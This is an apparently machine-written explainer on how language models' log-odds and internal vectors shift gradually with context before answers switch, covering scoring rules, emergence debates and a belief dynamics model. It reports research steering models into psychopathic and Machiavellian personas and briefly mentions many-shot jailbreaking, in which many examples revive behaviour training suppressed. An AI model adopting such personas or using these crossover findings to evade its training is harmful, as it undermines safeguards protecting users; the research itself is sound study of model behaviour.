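# Measuring gradual shifts inside language models as their context grows, before their answers change

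## What changes in a language model as its context grows, and what can be measured?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour can change as the context gets longer. After enough examples of an unusual rule, a model that had been ignoring the rule begins to follow it. After enough questionnaire answers in a character's voice, it begins to answer as that character. People who score only the final answers often see a sudden switch, but the probabilities behind those answers, and the internal vectors that produce the probabilities, may have been changing for some time before it. Researchers can measure both in several ways. It is easy to confuse the question of whether they change before the switch with the question of whether those changes are related to it.

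### How a model gets from text to an answer

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Most current models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a feedforward network. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road". The feedforward network then processes each position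 separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. In models of this kind, no position can draw on later tokens, which matters a good deal for measurement.

The usual picture of how the layers fit together comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can stop at any layer and examine what has built up so far.

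After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* gives a toy example with four possible words after "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the log-odds of "all" against "the" equal the difference between their logits, 0.3.

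The next step is to choose a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. Dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax makes the draw more or less predictable. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95.

Suppose extra context raised the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.1 and left the other three logits unchanged. Its probability would rise from 33% to 37%, but greedy decoding would still print "all". A second increase of the same size, to 1.3, would switch the answer to "the", so only the second of two equal increases would be visible in the text. With sampling, a single answer can differ between runs even when the context hasn't changed, so researchers need either many samples or the probabilities themselves.

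### Learning without a change of weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers its layers multiply by, and using the model doesn't change them. Jurafsky and Martin define in-context learning as learning that takes place during prompting and updates no weights. Only the context and the activations (the vectors inside the network) change, and whatever the model learned from the context is lost when the conversation ends.

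*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) gives a small example. The prompt contains two sums in which the minus sign means plus, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the problem 8 − 3. Every leading model in the test switched its answer from 5 to 11.

A transformer computes one vector per position at each layer, using only the text up to that position. Adding text at the end therefore leaves the earlier vectors unchanged and creates new ones that are computed from more context. When researchers report that a representation shifts with context, they are comparing vectors at different positions in one text, or at matching places in prompts of different lengths, rather than tracking a single state that changes as the text comes in.

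Context length is also only a rough guide to what a model has received. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models of that time relied more on examples near the question than on distant ones, and that their performance levelled off when the examples contradicted preferences from training. Two contexts of equal length can therefore produce different behaviour, and a longer context does not guarantee that a model will fully follow its examples.

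### Two ways to vary the context

In a single-context design, the researcher gives the model one long text and takes measurements at many positions along it. Kossen and colleagues did this with prompts made of labelled examples. Because a model predicts the next token at every position, one run over a long prompt shows what it predicts for each label after seeing no examples, one example, two examples and so on. This gave them results, without extra computation, for every number of examples that fitted into the model's context, and they averaged these results over 500 random sets of examples. The graph-tracing experiments, in which a model reads a long walk through a network of words, also suit this design.

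In a separate-prompt design, the researcher builds a new prompt for each context length and ends it with a test question. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 worked examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 128. It records the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and estimates the crossover point N*, the context length at which the target answer becomes more probable than its alternative.

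Sometimes one length is not enough to describe the context. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), the model is given examples of one kind of mathematical function, then examples of another, and has to predict a value of the second. The experiment varies the number of examples of each kind over 13 settings from 0 to 20, and runs 1,000 trials with newly drawn functions for every combination.

If the text up to the point of measurement is identical, both designs give the same numbers, since later text cannot affect the measurement. The designs differ in what experimenters put around that point. In a single long context, each step tests a different item, so a jump between the 16th and 17th examples may mean only that the 17th question was easier. Neighbouring readings also share nearly all their context, so a statistical test cannot treat them as independent.

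With a separate prompt for each context length, experimenters can ask the same question at every length and draw new examples each time. But each length needs its own run, and experimenters tend to leave gaps. If they measure only at 16 and 32 examples, they can't tell a jump at 20 from a steady climb.

In a real conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context, so one odd answer can lead to another. These experiments mostly leave out this effect. Kossen, Li, Bigelow and their colleagues supplied the example answers themselves.

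### What researchers can read, and what they can change

The most direct measurement is the probability the model gives each candidate answer. For answers of several tokens, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) adds up the tokens' log-probabilities and rescales the totals so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from the model's internal vectors, such as which task the examples demonstrate. The logit lens applies the model's own final decoding step to an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers this method and a refinement called the tuned lens. Geometric measures compare many vectors at once, for instance to check whether the path through successive tokens' vectors has straightened.

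A clear change in one of these measurements may be only weakly related to performance. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports settings in which the straightening did not correlate with the model's ability to solve the task.

Measuring anything except the output probabilities requires access to the inside of the model, which outside researchers have only when its makers publish the weights. Li and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of the evidence thus comes from models far smaller than the largest in use.

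Taking a reading leaves the model's computation alone. Three interventions alter it to see what happens to the output:

- Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head. The course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) count a component as important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour.
- Patching copies an activation from one run into another, for example from a prompt with eight examples into a prompt with none.
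- Steering adds a direction to an internal vector, turning v into v + m·d, where d is the direction and m sets how hard to push.

### Gradual, early and causal

A report that a language model changes internally before its answer switches may contain three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the change is gradual when measured more finely than by the final answer, that it appears inside the model before the output changes, and that this early change causes the later change in output.

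To show that a change is gradual, researchers need a continuous measure, readings at closely spaced context lengths, and curves for individual contexts as well as averages. Without the individual curves, abrupt changes can look gradual. If each of 500 prompts produces an abrupt switch at a different context length, the average curve will still slope smoothly.

For this reason, some of the best-known results do not settle what happens within a single context. Kossen and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the correct labels kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. This is good evidence that accuracy misses some changes, though in this case the change it missed came after the change in accuracy. Bigelow and colleagues used a smooth curve to predict behaviour on held-out data, with a correlation of 0.98, but they note that their formula fits averages better than raw data.

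To show that a change appears inside a model before it appears in the output, researchers have to measure both at the same context lengths and report the lead, which is the amount of context by which one changes before the other. They also have to compare a probe's raw score with the log-odds of the answer rather than with the printed answer, because the score and the log-odds can both change gradually. A greedily decoded answer stays the same until it switches to a different one, so the probe's score can easily seem to change first for that reason alone.

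Within any one run, a middle layer computes its result before the last layer does, but this is not evidence that anything happened at a shorter context length. Different tasks also use different words, so a probe that seems to detect the task may be detecting vocabulary instead. Li and colleagues checked for this with a set of tasks that share their vocabulary, and the probes stayed accurate.

A signal that clearly appears before the answer changes may still be a by-product rather than a cause. Li and colleagues could tell 14 tasks apart almost perfectly from the vectors at all the formatting tokens they tested, including the "Q" and the line breaks. They then copied those vectors into prompts that contained no examples. For most tasks, vectors from the colon just before the answer restored much of the model's performance, while vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost none,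 even though the task could be read from them too. Failing to restore performance this way is weaker evidence than succeeding, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the useful information may be spread across several tokens or layers.

Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed fewer examples to adopt a persona when they steered it towards that persona, and more when they steered it away. Steering along a chosen direction can therefore change when the model switches, but this does not show that the model's own early drift along that direction causes the switch when no one steers it. To test that, a researcher would have to reverse only the early change, at the positions where it appears, keep the rest of the text in place, and see whether the answer then switches later or not at all.

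## Why can a steady internal change look like a sudden switch in answers?

A model's preference for one answer over another, measured in log-odds, can grow by the same amount with every example and still produce a sudden switch in answers. With greedy decoding, the output changes only when a different answer takes the lead. Even a graph of the probabilities will have a flat start, a steep climb and a flat end, because converting log-odds into probabilities compresses changes near 0 and 1 and stretches those in the middle. It is therefore worth checking whether anything changed suddenly before asking whether an early internal change causes a later switch in answers.

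### One steady change, worked through

Take a yes/no question to which a model would normally answer "No". Suppose each example in the context raises the log-odds of the target answer, "Yes", by 0.1:

log-odds = −6 + 0.1N

The sigmoid function, written σ, turns log-odds into a probability. It is the softmax function with only two options:

p = σ(log-odds) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

| Examples (N) | Log-odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" | Rise since previous row | Greedy answer |
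|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | | No |
| 20 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.016 | No |
| 40 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | No |
| 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | tie |
| 80 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 | Yes |

The log-odds rises by 2 from each row to the next, but the greedy answer switches only once, at N = 60. At 59 examples, the log-odds has covered 98% of the distance from −6 to 0, and the model still prints "No". If the log-odds had stayed at −6 for 59 examples and then jumped to 6, the printed answers would have been the same.

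The probability of "Yes" shows more of the change than the answer does, but it doesn't rise at a constant rate. Its slope is 0.1 × p × (1 − p), so one more example adds about 0.025 percentage points at the start and 2.5 points at the crossover. The climb from 10% to 90% still takes 44 examples, from about N = 38 to N = 82, so the sigmoid alone produces a gradual rise. The switch becomes sudden when a threshold converts the probability into an answer.

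How steep that slope looks depends on the rate of change and on how the graph is drawn. If each example added 1 to the log-odds instead of 0.1, the climb from 10% to 90% would take between four and five examples. Researchers also often double the number of examples at each step. In the original example, the probabilities at 15, 30, 60 and 120 examples are 0.01, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.998, so almost the whole rise happens in the two steps from 30 to 120.

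The log-odds is the difference between two logits, each of which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final vector. If that vector moves at a constant rate in one direction, the log-odds also changes at a constant rate. This is the simplest way for a steady internal change to produce a sudden change in the text, but it does not establish how earlier layers change. Because the log-odds and the printed answer come from the same logits, a rise in the log-odds before the answer switches does not show that the inside of the model changed first.

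Whether a change looks steady also depends on the scale. In the same case, the odds (the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No") multiply by 7.4 every 20 examples, so a graph of them would curve sharply upward. The main reason to prefer log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

### The argument about model size

This dispute first arose over model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of score could create many of the reported jumps.

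Their argument starts with a calculation. Suppose the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models get larger, and the task is a sum whose answer has five digits, one token each. If the score is 1 when every digit is correct and 0 otherwise, and errors in different digits are independent, the expected score is p⁵. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected score goes from 0.03 to 0.33 to 0.77, while the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The weakest model gets half the digits right on average, but its score of 0.03 makes it look incapable of the task.

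Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. The improvement looked smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models were more accurate than chance.

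"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in an earlier list for BIG-Bench appeared under two scores. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the paper replaced the second score with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

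Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, later proved more generally that a score with a threshold can jump even when every underlying step is arbitrarily small. They also asked a group of language models for answers with several parts. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

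A smoother score is not necessarily better. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that if a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, its answer is one token away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. They also collect cases where jumps remain under continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for such cases, writing that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages.

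A threshold or an all-or-nothing score distorts a smoothly changing quantity in the same way whether the model is getting larger or the context is getting longer, because the arithmetic is the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues expected smooth change because of scaling laws, which describe how the average error of separately trained models falls as the models grow. But those laws don't imply that a single model will change smoothly as it reads more examples, so that needs its own evidence. This evidence is easier to collect than evidence across model sizes, because a researcher can test the same weights at every context length, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had public access to only four sizes of GPT-3.

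Replacing accuracy with a Brier score removes the threshold, but the Brier score is calculated from probabilities, so it still reflects the bend of the sigmoid. To see whether a change is steady in the sense of the worked example, a researcher also has to look at the log-odds.

### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow and colleagues propose a belief dynamics model to explain why log-odds should rise smoothly with context. In this model, a "belief" is the probability of a concept, such as a persona, implied by a language model's behaviour. They derive the belief dynamics formula from Bayes' rule, with two added assumptions about evidence and one about steering.

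**The prior.** Let c be the target concept, for instance a psychopathic persona, and let c′ be everything else. After the model has read a context x, Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equals the prior log-odds, b, plus a term for the evidence in the context. b is negative for a persona that training has suppressed.

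In the experiments, every example answer matches the persona. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that contradicts a concept lowers the concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. N examples therefore lower the log-likelihood of c′ by N times that amount and leave that of c unchanged. The evidence for c grows in proportion to N, which gives a straight line like the one in the worked example, where b was −6.

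In earlier experiments with long lists of examples, each further example improved a model's predictions by less than the one before. The error on the nth example falls towards a floor roughly as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up these terms over N examples gives about [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues scale the evidence down to match, to γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

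Bayes' rule does not require this last step. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) instead multiplies the number of examples by a fitted constant, which changes how much each example counts but gives later examples the same weight as earlier ones.

**Steering.** Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the concept as a direction d in its internal vectors, and that the log-odds of the concept rises in proportion to how much of d a vector contains. Steering with strength m adds m·d to the vector, which adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant. This amount doesn't depend on the context, so they treat steering as a change in the prior.

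Putting the terms together gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

(An intermediate equation in the paper has conflicting signs; these are the signs of the final version.) At the crossover point N* the log-odds is zero, so γN^(1−α) must equal −(a·m + b). Solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already above zero, the target is the more probable answer without any examples.

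With the numbers from the worked example (b = −6, γ = 0.1, α = 0), N* is 60. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves it to 40, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 80. If α is 0.5 instead, and γ is chosen to keep the unsteered crossover at 60, the same steering moves it to about 27 and 107. Because of diminishing returns, the log-odds then changes fastest at the very beginning, covering half the distance from −6 to zero in the first 15 examples. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this early change.

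### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets correspond to psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and two to forms of moral nihilism. In each set, "Yes" matches the persona for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by favouring one word.

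They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one layer while giving it 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. To find the steering direction, they subtracted the model's average activation on one kind of answer from its average on the other. For every combination of example count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly drawn sets of examples. The 29 steering strengths they used for fitting gave 725 averages per persona, to which they fitted only four parameters (a, b, γ and α).

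For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and 0.97 for crossover points. In two other models of similar size, these correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on both measures for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

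The formula holds only for moderate steering. With very strong steering in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 50%, even in long contexts, instead of continuing towards 0% or 100%. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

These results are good evidence that much of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. On average, answers that seem to flip follow a curve with four parameters, and its formula can be used to predict roughly where the flip will come. The formula also explains why a small change can matter so much near the crossover. In the worked example, ten more examples raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.2% to 0.7% if the model starts with none, but from 50% to 73% if it starts with 60.

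### What a good fit leaves open

The test was easier than the correlations make it seem. Bigelow and colleagues left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, but never a context length. They showed that the formula can fill in the curve for a new steering strength, usually when it has been fitted to strengths on both sides, but not that a formula fitted to contexts of up to 32 examples would predict what happens at 128. The models also matched the personas almost perfectly over long stretches of the data, so other S-shaped curves that level off near 1 might fit nearly as well.

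A good fit also doesn't identify what the model is computing. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula, with an added floor and ceiling, to a task in which Llama-3.1-8B reads walks through a network of words and predicts the next word. The model could do this by working out the structure of the network, or by using an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Some of the fitted values seemed to favour the first explanation, but after also altering the model's activations, the researchers concluded that both processes probably operate together.

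The claim that steering changes the prior also has a limit, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found with a coin-tossing task in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They steered models that had read a record of coin tosses, then showed them 16 more tosses. When they kept the steering on throughout, as Bigelow and colleagues had done, it added a constant to the log-odds, as the formula requires. When they added the steering vector only once, at the end of the record, it changed the prediction at first, but the new tosses largely undid the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the effect survived, compared with 42% for a preference that came from real tosses. Neutral text of the same length left the effect in place, so the new evidence must have removed it. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but in Qwen3.8-27B the effect of steering once lasted about as well as that of real evidence. The term a·m therefore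 describes continuous steering and may not describe a one-time change in belief.

The formula also assumes two possibilities, the target concept and everything else. Bigelow and colleagues tested a task with three labels, in which the model had to learn a scrambled version of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the correlation was still 0.96. But with three labels, the printed answer can switch before the log-odds of the target against everything else reaches zero. For example, an answer with a probability of 40% is the greedy choice if the other two have 35% and 25%.

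For studying gradual change, the formula's most serious limitation is that it describes averages over 100 sets of examples. Abrupt switches at different context lengths can average out to a smooth curve, so the 0.98 does not show that any single context shifts steadily. Averaging more results may even make the curve smoother. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which follows AI agents as they learn from practice environments, S-shaped curves fitted better as the average included more tasks.

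Within a single context, how quickly a model adjusts can depend on which property of its predictions one measures. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a model a long series of numbers, with the first 1,000 scattered around 300 and the rest around 700. After the change, the average of the model's predictions settled quickly at the new level, but their spread widened sharply and took longer to settle.

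In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy or sad the story was. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The belief dynamics model depends on the log-odds moving in one direction, as they do when every example in a list supports the same persona. Ordinary text can move the log-odds either way, by amounts that vary from sentence to sentence, so its length alone does not reliably predict where the answer will switch.

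## What do log-probabilities and Brier scores show that accuracy hides?

Context length alone does not determine where an answer will switch, so researchers have to measure how close a model is to switching at each length. Accuracy does not measure this, because it is the same whether the target has a probability of 0.2% or 49%. The target's log-probability clearly distinguishes those two cases. The Brier score does too, but it changes little while the target is still improbable.

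### Computing the log-probability of a target

To get the log-probability of a target token, a researcher takes its logit and subtracts the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula:

log p(target) = z(target) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logits that predict a token are at the position just before it. Reading them at the token's own position gives the prediction for the next token instead. This mistake is easy to make because the code still runs.

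When the targets are already in the text, like the labels in a long list of worked examples, a single run gives all their log-probabilities. Kossen and colleagues measured them this way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* used 50 such prompts for each model and dataset, each with as many examples as the context would hold, but left out the last tenth of the context because many models got worse near the end.

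To repeat a test question at different context lengths, the researcher adds it after N examples, records the target's log-probability, and removes the question before moving to the next length. Otherwise, later measurements would come from a context that also contained earlier copies of the question.

The log-probability has to be measured for the same target answer throughout. The log-probability of whatever answer the model gives is a different measure, and it doesn't always indicate correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared answer probability with correctness for Qwen3-8B-Base. More probable answers were much more often correct on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and somewhat more often correct on four other benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, more probable answers were less often correct.

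### Several tokens, several wordings

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the answer's earlier tokens. If the first token has a probability of 0.02 and the second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the total is −3.91 − 0.11 = −4.02. Nearly all of that comes from the first token, so extra context will mostly change the total by changing how the model starts its answer.

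Each additional token can only lower an answer's total log-probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Some researchers divide the total by the number of tokens, but the result is no longer the answer's log-probability. The rescaling in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* doesn't remove the disadvantage, because it leaves the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities unchanged. An answer's length stays the same as the context grows, so it has little effect on the shape of that answer's curve. It can, however, affect where the curves of two answers cross.

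Some models write 23 as "2" followed by "3", so the probability that an answer starts with "2" includes the probabilities of 20 and 23 as well as 2. For these models, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of 23 by multiplying the probability of "2" by that of "3" after "2". It counts "2" as a complete answer only if the next token ends the response.

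A model can also word the same answer in several ways, so the researcher has to add the probabilities of those wordings before taking the logarithm. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "yes" has 0.20, the answer has a probability of 0.50 and a log-probability of −0.69. Suppose more context changes the two figures to 0.10 and 0.40. The answer is as probable as before, but a researcher tracking only "Yes" would see its log-probability fall from −1.20 to −2.30.

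### Why the alternatives matter

The log-probability of a target can rise for reasons unrelated to the choice under study. Suppose a model given no examples usually begins with an introductory phrase, so "Yes" has a probability of 0.001 and "No" has 0.05. After a few examples with one-word answers, the model follows that format, and the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.50. The log-probability of "Yes" has risen by 2.3, but only because the model has learned to answer in one word. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are still −3.9.

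The model's answer depends on how probable each option is relative to the others, and log-odds against a named alternative also capture this comparison. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that accuracy was hard to predict from scale because it depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong options as well as the probability of the correct one.

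Log-odds can also mislead, because it doesn't show how likely the model is to give either answer. If "Yes" has a probability of one in a million and "No" one in a hundred million, the log-odds is 4.6 in favour of "Yes", although the model will almost never say either. It is safest to report the log-odds together with the total probability of the answers being compared.

### Log score and Brier score

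Statisticians call a method of grading forecasts a proper scoring rule if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, write the condition as

S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q) for every forecast P

where Q is the true distribution and S(P, Q) is the average score of P when outcomes come from Q. This is for scores where higher is better. The log score, which is the log-probability of what actually happened, is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, with the direction reversed because lower is better.

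The plain probability of the outcome is not a proper score. If the right answer is "Yes" 70% of the time, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who reports complete certainty scores 0.70. Accuracy is 70% for every forecast above 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to maximise the plain probability of the observed label. The models' log-odds became eight to ten times larger, though the evidence in the data had not changed.

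When there are two options and the researcher has fixed the target in advance, the log-probability, the Brier score and the log-odds are all functions of a single number, p. They contain the same information and differ in where they are sensitive. The running example, in which each example adds 0.1 to a log-odds of −6, shows how much this matters:

| Examples (N) | Log-odds of "Yes" | Log-probability of "Yes" | Brier score |
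|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6.0 | 1.99 |
| 20 | −4 | −4.0 | 1.93 |
| 40 | −2 | −2.1 | 1.55 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.001 |

Over the first 20 examples, the log-probability rises a third of the way to its maximum of zero, while the Brier score falls by 3% of its range. With two options, the Brier score is 2(1 − p)², so each further example lowers it by about 0.4 × p × (1 − p)². This reduction is close to zero when p is close to zero. A researcher with only the Brier score could easily conclude that the first 20 examples had no effect.

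The Brier score falls fastest when p is one third, at N = 53, whereas p itself rises fastest at N = 60. The steepest points of the two curves are therefore seven examples apart, even though both curves come from the same p.

The log-probability flattens at the other end, rising by only 0.11 between 80 and 100 examples even though the log-odds still rises by 2.

The log score's sensitivity to low-probability targets becomes a problem in averages. Suppose 99 of 100 questions have a target probability of 0.90 and one has a target probability of one in a billion. Raising that one to one in a million would not noticeably change the answers, yet it would improve the average log score as much as raising the other 99 from 0.90 to 0.965. In the average Brier score, the effect of the change to the one question would be negligible compared with that of the change to the other 99.

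If a forecast gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs, its log score is minus infinity. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) avoids this in its reference predictors by adding a billionth to the probability of every outcome and rescaling. The worst possible score is then about −20.7, so the largest penalty depends on the researcher's choice of constant.

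### A threshold that survived the Brier score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps in performance across model sizes disappear under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported some that persist. They plotted performance against training loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token in the training text, for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at regular points during training. On MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

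When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, the tipping point stayed where it was. The sigmoid that converts log-odds to probability has three quarters of its maximum slope at a probability of 0.25, so a steady rise in log-odds from there should have been visible. The sigmoid's shape therefore does not obviously explain the tipping point either.

The Brier score fell before the tipping point but never went below 0.75, so the fall is not evidence of early progress. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four options, so a model with no information about the questions does best by giving each option a probability of 0.25, which yields a score of 0.75.

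The Brier score can fall even when the right answer becomes no more likely. Suppose a question has four options and the right one has a probability of 0.25 throughout. If one wrong option holds the remaining 0.75, the Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If the three wrong options share it evenly, the score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The log-probability of the right answer is −1.39 in both cases, but its log-odds against the strongest wrong option rise from −1.1 to 0. The model has become less confident in a mistake, which is a real change but not the same as learning the answer. The same thing could happen as a model reads more examples, so with more than two options, a falling Brier score should be reported with the log-probability of the right answer.

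Jumps can also remain under a continuous score when training runs fall into distinct groups, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They replaced the final layers of a small Qwen model with random values 80 times and retrained the model each time. With 10% of the MMLU training data, the 80 results formed two separate clusters, whether the researchers scored accuracy or log-probabilities. In their addition experiments, the average over many runs rose fairly smoothly with model size, while individual runs could jump.

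Both studies concern training rather than context, but they show that a continuous score is worth using because it can reveal sharp changes as well as gradual ones.

### Curves fitted to the probabilities

Once researchers have probabilities at many context lengths, they can fit a curve to them. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* derives one by assuming that a model weighs possible tasks by Bayes' rule. With two tasks, the target's probability after N examples is

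p(N) = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻

P⁺ is the target's probability under the task the examples demonstrate, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternative task. The weight w is the probability of the demonstrated task given the examples so far. Its log-odds start at log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated and alternative tasks. Each example then adds K × log(P⁺/P⁻), where K measures how much the model learns from each example.

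The log-odds of the task therefore rises in a straight line, as in the belief dynamics model without diminishing returns. But the answer's probability has a floor at P⁻ and a ceiling at P⁺, and the floor can hide early evidence even in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of the task is −6 + 0.1N, with P⁻ = 0.1 and P⁺ = 0.9. Over the first 20 examples, the log-odds of the task rises by 2, while the log-odds of the answer rises only from −2.18 to −2.05. Between 40 and 60 examples, the log-odds of the answer rises from −1.42 to 0. The measured log-odds can therefore bend even when evidence builds up at a constant rate.

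The main rival is a power law, in which the average negative log-probability of the target falls towards a floor L:

−log p(N) = C·N^(−α) + L

It comes from research on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt with very many examples brings back behaviour that training had suppressed. A power law falls fastest at the beginning, whereas the Bayesian curve can start almost flat.

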